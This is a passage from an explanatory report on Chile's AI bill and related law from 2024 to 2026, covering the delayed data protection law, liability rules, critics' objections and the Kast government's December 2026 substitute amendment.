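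On 20 October the Senate's constitution committee unanimously backed a bill that would delay the law by a year and enlarge the Agency's governing council from three members to five. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) adds that the President appoints the members with the agreement of two thirds of the Senate. That threshold makes it harder for a government to fill the council with allies, but easier for the opposition to hold up appointments. Later that month the Senate was working on a version that would bring the law into force in October 2027 and give the council five members, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026).

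Congress approved delaying Law 21.719 to 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Chamber's vote left the text ready to become law, with a provision for appointing the council early. The council's final size and the text's publication in the official gazette are unconfirmed. If the text was not published by 1 December, Law 21.719 would have taken effect on its original date with no working Agency to enforce it.

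Two days later, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense if the state uses them to appoint the council, set up the Agency and publish its guidance on time. The delay could also mean that the Agency has to learn to enforce the data law and the AI law at once. If Congress passed the AI bill in 2027 with its original timetable, the AI law would take effect in January 2028, less than three months after the data law.

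### Constitutional and consumer law

Chileans can already challenge some uses of AI without the Agency. They can use the *recurso de protección*, a fast constitutional action, to ask a Court of Appeals to protect certain fundamental rights. In one such case, in August 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The action can stop a violation, but it does not lead to compensation or a fine.

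Consumer law covers another large group of cases. Sernac has issued a circular on protecting consumers when companies use AI, discussed in the University of Chile thesis *Inteligencia artificial en las relaciones de consumo*. Such circulars bind only Sernac's staff, but companies can learn from them how Sernac will interpret the law. If a shop's chatbot misled a customer about a refund, Sernac could act under consumer law while the Agency examined whether the shop had told the customer they were talking to a machine. The AI bill does not specify how the two should coordinate, and Sernac has no seat on the Council.

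### Civil liability

A fine would not compensate the applicant, who would have to sue. Under article 28, a person who suffers damage from the use of an AI system can ask a civil court to stop the harmful conduct, award damages, order measures to prevent further harm and have the judgment published in a newspaper at the defendant's expense. Article 29 applies Chile's summary procedure to these claims, and the Supreme Court welcomed this procedure as faster. The Court was puzzled by a clause that allows publication only when the judgment expressly orders it, since a court's orders must always appear in its judgment.

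The message describes this liability as fault-based. The applicant would have to prove that the operator acted carelessly, that the applicant suffered damage and that the carelessness caused it. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern's strongest criticism is that the company will usually hold the evidence and the bill does not shift the burden of proof. A rejected applicant does not see the training data or the scores of the other 499 candidates. EU law will make claims easier for people injured by defective products. Under a directive that member states must apply by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, the victim need not prove fault, and courts can presume a defect in technically complex cases.

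The two lawyers also argue that judges would have to decide for themselves how careful an operator should have been. In Chilean law, breaking a safety rule can itself establish fault, as when a driver runs a red light and hits someone. They doubt that the bill's duties work this way, because the link between the duties and the harm is less clear. They are right about their example, the duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. The argument is weaker for high-risk systems. If a diagnostic tool lacks the accuracy that article 8 requires and misses a tumour, the link between the breach and the injury is about as direct as in the red-light case.

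Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern have further doubts about who can sue. The bill defines an "affected person" as a natural person exposed to an AI system, which would exclude a company that a text generator defames. However, article 28 refers to "the person" who suffers damage, not the "affected person", so a company could argue that it qualifies. They also ask whether victims can sue when somebody else was using the system, and they think the bill should explicitly give victims that right. The job applicant's ability to sue would depend on this, because the applicant never used the ranking software.

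The bill would allow claims against more defendants than consumer law does. In July 2024, in a case against the paper companies CMPC Tissue and SCA, the Supreme Court held that consumer law generally makes a supplier liable only to consumers with whom it has a contract. Article 28 of the bill would allow a claim against any operator in the supply chain, though each would be liable only for its own fault.

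In their last major objection, the lawyers say the bill ignores the people who use AI systems. This is true of private users, such as someone who makes a fake sexual image of a classmate at home, but not of companies that buy AI systems to improve their own processes, which the lawyers also include. Those companies count as deployers and therefore as operators. The classmate could still sue the private user under the Civil Code, but the bill has no rule for dividing the damages between the user and the company that supplied the tool.

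## What critics and Congress sought to change, 2024 to 2026

The liability rules that Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern criticised may no longer be in the bill. By December 2025 the Chamber of Deputies had sent the Senate a text with 18 permanent articles. Amunátegui and colleagues count 32 in the original bill, although the text of the government's message has 31. Their outline of the shorter version mentions neither civil liability nor the Council.

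### The Chamber's shorter text

After the mid-2024 merger, the Chamber's committee worked on the government's bill and the 2023 motion as one file. The file kept the motion's date and authors, as the fact sheet from Facultad de Medicina UC shows. So in 2026 the Chilean press was still writing about a 2023 bill on AI, robotics and related technologies, although most of the content came from Boric's government. Later descriptions of the text do not mention the national commission that would have licensed AI systems under the motion.

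Amunátegui and colleagues count more than 35 witnesses before the committee in 2023 and 2024, from public bodies, companies, universities and civil society. One was the IFPI, the record industry's international federation, which represents some 8,000 producers in more than 70 countries. Its legal adviser, Fernando Silva Cunich, spoke in August 2024. The industry wants its recordings protected when others use them, but the use of protected works was still unsettled more than two years after he spoke.

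The government amended its own bill five times in the Chamber. For example, deputies who wanted the Agency to be able to switch off a dangerous system needed Boric's ministers to propose that power.

The text that reached the Senate had six titles instead of ten and one transitional article instead of four. It kept the principles, the risk classification, support for innovation, a rule on confidentiality and the penalties. The changes to individual articles are unconfirmed, as are the date and result of the Chamber's vote. If the deputies did remove the Council, someone else would have to propose the list of high-risk systems. The ministry could write it alone, or Congress could put it in the law, as the EU did.

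### Would the law slow AI down?

The free-market think tank LyD made the best-known economic objection in January 2025. It cited an International Monetary Fund study to argue that AI strongly complements many professional jobs, and it contrasted the bill's European approach with self-regulation in the United States. If AI does make professionals more productive, a law that delays its adoption also delays those gains, even when it prevents some harm.

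Under the Boric government's plan, companies would classify their own systems, Semanario Local reported, so they would not have to wait for an official before launching a product. That addressed part of the concern, but a company might still hesitate because it could not tell whether its product was legal.

Several witnesses raised that problem in the Chamber. Amazon argued that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad and the bill could overlap with existing laws. The complaint is fair for bans such as the one on social scoring, which might cover ordinary credit scores, though Amazon sells AI services and has an obvious interest in narrower rules.

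Amunátegui and colleagues also cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness, which warned that overlapping and uncertain rules could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. They note that some companies were considering whether to release their models in Europe at all. This evidence is weaker than it looks as a forecast for Chile because most of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply when they wrote. Any slowdown by then came from companies' expectations, other European laws or causes unrelated to regulation.

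### One general law or rules for each sector

Besides objecting to the cost, the three UC academics argue that legislators cannot sort AI by function in advance now that one general-purpose model can do many jobs. The European Commission drafted its Act in 2021, before generative AI became widespread, and the EU's negotiators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Under that chapter, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. The academics expected most new frontier models to reach this threshold in 2025, which would make it a poor way to identify exceptional ones.

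Chile's 2024 bill has no such threshold, so that part of the criticism does not apply. The argument about functions is only partly right. Risk tiers apply to uses, so one model can fall into different tiers. This is difficult for the company that makes the model, because it cannot know how its customers will use it. A better rule on what model makers must tell their customers would help, whether or not Congress kept the tiers.

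Second, the academics argue that Chile has a small AI industry and fewer resources than the EU, which already had strong data protection and cybersecurity laws to build on and far more money for enforcement. They therefore favour simpler rules for the areas that matter most. Their report recommends regulating AI sector by sector, dropping the risk categories and applying technical standards to the way developers build models. A banking supervisor, for example, is likely to know more about credit models than a new data protection agency. Congress could add sector-specific rules to existing statutes, including the 2023 law on financial technology and the 2024 law on cybersecurity.

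Boletín 17.795-19 would regulate realistic AI imitations of a person's face, body or voice, which the 2024 bill largely missed. This narrower approach is appealing because Congress can debate deepfakes without first agreeing on a definition of high risk for every other use.

Hiring software is a harder case, because a vendor can sell the same product to a bank, a hospital and a shop. Sectoral rules could impose different duties on each customer or leave one of them with none. Chile's public sector also shows how easily a sectoral approach can stop at advice. Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a paper for Chile's Library of Congress, found that the state had relied mainly on guidance and ethical codes:

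| Date | Who issued it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Ministry of Science, to 309 public bodies | Consider first whether AI is the right tool; tell people when the state uses it |
| August 2024 | Transparency council | Publish information on automated systems that affect rights, such as those that allocate subsidies or school places |
| October 2025 | Supreme Court | Judges must make the decision themselves and check any citation that an AI system gives them |

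These requests are sensible, but the judges' code expressly creates no legal duties and the council's text contains only recommendations. A parent whose child loses a school place because of a faulty algorithm could ask for information under the existing transparency law, but could not rely on a general AI statute. A sectoral approach would give that parent more only if Congress amended the education rules, and Congress would then have to amend the rules on subsidies and other areas of government.

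### Stronger protection for rights

Others wanted the law to protect people better. Durand-González and Gerbaud-Kern criticised its approach to compensation because victims would have to prove carelessness with evidence that the company holds. Amunátegui and colleagues think the bill would discourage local investment and still fail to protect fundamental rights effectively. Civil society groups gave evidence to the Chamber, but what any human rights organisation asked for is unconfirmed.

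The bill's defenders can reply that Law 21.719 will let people object to important automated decisions and ask for a human to review them, so the AI law need not repeat those rights. Relying on that law is reasonable for decisions about loans or job applications, but it does less about the police, who would have a wide exemption from the 2024 bill's ban on live facial recognition. A legislator worried about state surveillance would want that exemption narrowed, and could still agree with LyD that ordinary companies face too many vague rules.

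Contreras's position on these criticisms is unconfirmed, as are any testimony he gave to Congress and any reaction he had to the 2026 changes.

### Kast's turn away from the European model

When Kast took office in March 2026, the bill was already in the Senate. In April, according to Guerra, it was before the committee on future challenges, science, technology and innovation. Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set out to rewrite it.

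Lincolao gave her main reason in August, when her ministry announced six priorities for 2026 to 2030. She said Chile could not limit itself to consuming AI and also had to create with it (Arriaza, 2026, *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*). Later that month, T13 reported that the government would file a substitute amendment within days. Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruent" and objected to its European focus on preventing risks and banning uses. The new text would draw on the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

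In October she called the choice between innovation and safety a false one and urged Chileans to leave fear out of the debate. Cooperativa reported that her amendment would be more flexible and have no risk categories. She said a country that only observes is "a passenger", so she wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level.

Boric's government had also wanted Chile to develop AI. He had called it "strategic and urgent" for Latin America to take part in developing the technology, and in February 2026, shortly before he left office, Chile led the launch of Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on data from the region, as Deslandes reports. The two governments disagree about whether a risk-based law hinders that aim. Lincolao has a point about uncertainty, since a start-up with no lawyers would struggle to apply a definition of "significant risk" that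 has no threshold. But the 2024 bill already exempted research and most testing before sale, and provided for sandboxes. Developers also need computing power, data and trained people, which a lighter law would not provide.

The foreign examples also need care. In January 2025 LyD could describe the American approach as self-regulation, but later that year California passed a law on large AI developers. Amunátegui and colleagues say the law will apply to more than half of the world's most important AI companies. Singapore relies largely on voluntary frameworks, but it also has regulators who know their sectors well and have the staff to guide companies. Chile could copy the frameworks quickly, but building regulators like these would take much longer.

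In September Lincolao led a delegation to Washington, visiting NASA and the White House, to learn how others handle standards and governance. The government was then still preparing its amendment, according to *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026). Earlier that month, Corvalán had reported experts' warnings that the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Lincolao's claim that this is a false dilemma does not resolve that difficulty. Safety and innovation can often go together, but a rule that makes a company check its hiring software for bias takes time and money, and somebody has to decide whether the check is worth it.

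### The committee votes without the government's text

The ministry had promised its proposal for the end of September but missed the date. On 26 October the Senate committee stopped waiting and unanimously approved the existing bill, according to Gandolfi (2026) in *Ley de IA en Chile*. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, whose five members come from the right and the left.

The senators approved only the idea of legislating, and Gandolfi warns against reading the vote as agreement on the articles or on companies' duties. A senator who wanted the European tiers and one who wanted to delete them could both vote in favour. Still, the result was better than the low prospects Gutiérrez and Hurtado had seen for the bill in August, because it showed that neither side wanted to end the discussion.

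The text before the senators kept the four tiers, the maximum fine of 20,000 UTM, and the bans on social scoring, harmful manipulation and live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Two other points are less clear. The Senate's summary, as CNN Chile reported it, refers to creating a body to supervise the law, impose fines and audit high-risk systems, but does not name the Agency. It also says the law covers foreign companies domiciled in Chile, whereas the 2024 bill covered any provider abroad whose system's output is used in Chile. The summary may be imprecise. If it is accurate, an American company with no domicile in Chile could sell hiring software to a retailer in Santiago without being subject to the law.

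### A dispute over tax

By early November, Lincolao's draft had drawn technical, legal and fiscal objections from the ministry that manages the President's bills, from Kast's advisers and from the Finance Ministry, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The fiscal dispute was over 100% accelerated depreciation, a tax benefit for technology companies.

This benefit lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit at once. Suppose a company buys servers for 1,000 million pesos and would normally deduct 200 million a year for five years. At a tax rate of 25%, the accelerated deduction cuts its first-year tax by 250 million pesos instead of 50 million. The company pays more tax in the next four years because it has nothing left to deduct. The state gets most of the money back, but it has to cover the shortfall in the meantime,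 which would be large if many data centres were built at once.

The Finance Ministry, under Jorge Quiroz, rejected the tax benefit, according to T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026). Opponents could also have challenged it on procedural grounds, because Chile's constitution requires tax laws to start in the Chamber of Deputies and the benefit first appeared in a Senate amendment.

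### The substitute amendment of December 2026

The government filed its amendment on Friday 4 December, the deadline the committee had proposed for changes. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as an enabling framework law, under which people may develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It concentrates on the state's own role and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Tax incentives and the use of protected works would be left for Congress to debate, so the Finance Ministry had got its way, at least initially.

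| | 2024 bill | Text before the Senate committee in October 2026 | Substitute amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent articles | 32, by the UC academics' count | 18 | Unconfirmed |
| Risk tiers | Four | Four | None, according to the plan reported in October |
| Bans on particular uses | Seven | Several, including social scoring | Unconfirmed |
| Approval before use | Not required | No requirement reported | Not required |
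| Penalties | Up to 20,000 UTM, imposed by the Agency | Up to 20,000 UTM; enforcer unclear | Those in other laws |

Lincolao said the amendment "enshrines the freedom to innovate". The 2024 bill did not require prior authorisation either, and Chile has no general AI law today that does. Only the deputies' 2023 motion would have introduced a licence. The provision could still matter if its exact wording stopped a future regulator from requiring one. The amendment's larger change is that it removes the risk tiers and the penalties written for AI.

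This would leave the rejected job applicant almost entirely dependent on other laws. The applicant could use the rights in Law 21.719 once it applies, in October 2027. But neither the retailer nor the American provider would have the duties on data quality, accuracy and human oversight that the 2024 bill imposed on high-risk systems. In a case involving an industrial robot, the data law would be of little use, and the worker would depend on workplace safety rules.

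The amendment adopts much of what the UC academics recommended a year earlier, dropping the risk categories and relying on sectoral law. They also wanted technical standards for building models, but it is unconfirmed whether the amendment includes any. In form, the amendment seems closer to Japan's 2025 AI promotion law, which has no penalties of its own, than to anything in the United States.

Its focus on the state could be a gain. If the government made its 2023 guidance binding, people could insist that a public body tell them when an algorithm helped decide their case. It is also the part closest to Contreras's research on automated decisions in public administration.

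### What comes next

The full Senate has to approve the idea of legislating before the committee can go through the articles, and whether it had done so by 4 December is unconfirmed. The committee would then choose between the Chamber's text and the government's or, in principle, combine them. For example, senators could keep a short list of bans and leave everything else to sectoral law.

Opponents may also argue that the amendment changes too much to count as an amendment, because the constitution requires changes to relate directly to a bill's central ideas. The government can answer that both texts regulate AI systems. It kept the bill's progress in Congress by amending it instead of introducing a new one.

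If the Senate adopts Kast's text, the bill returns to the Chamber for its third stage, where the deputies would have to accept or reject a law quite unlike the one they spent more than a year shortening. Whatever they reject would go to a mixed committee, which could negotiate over the risk tiers again.
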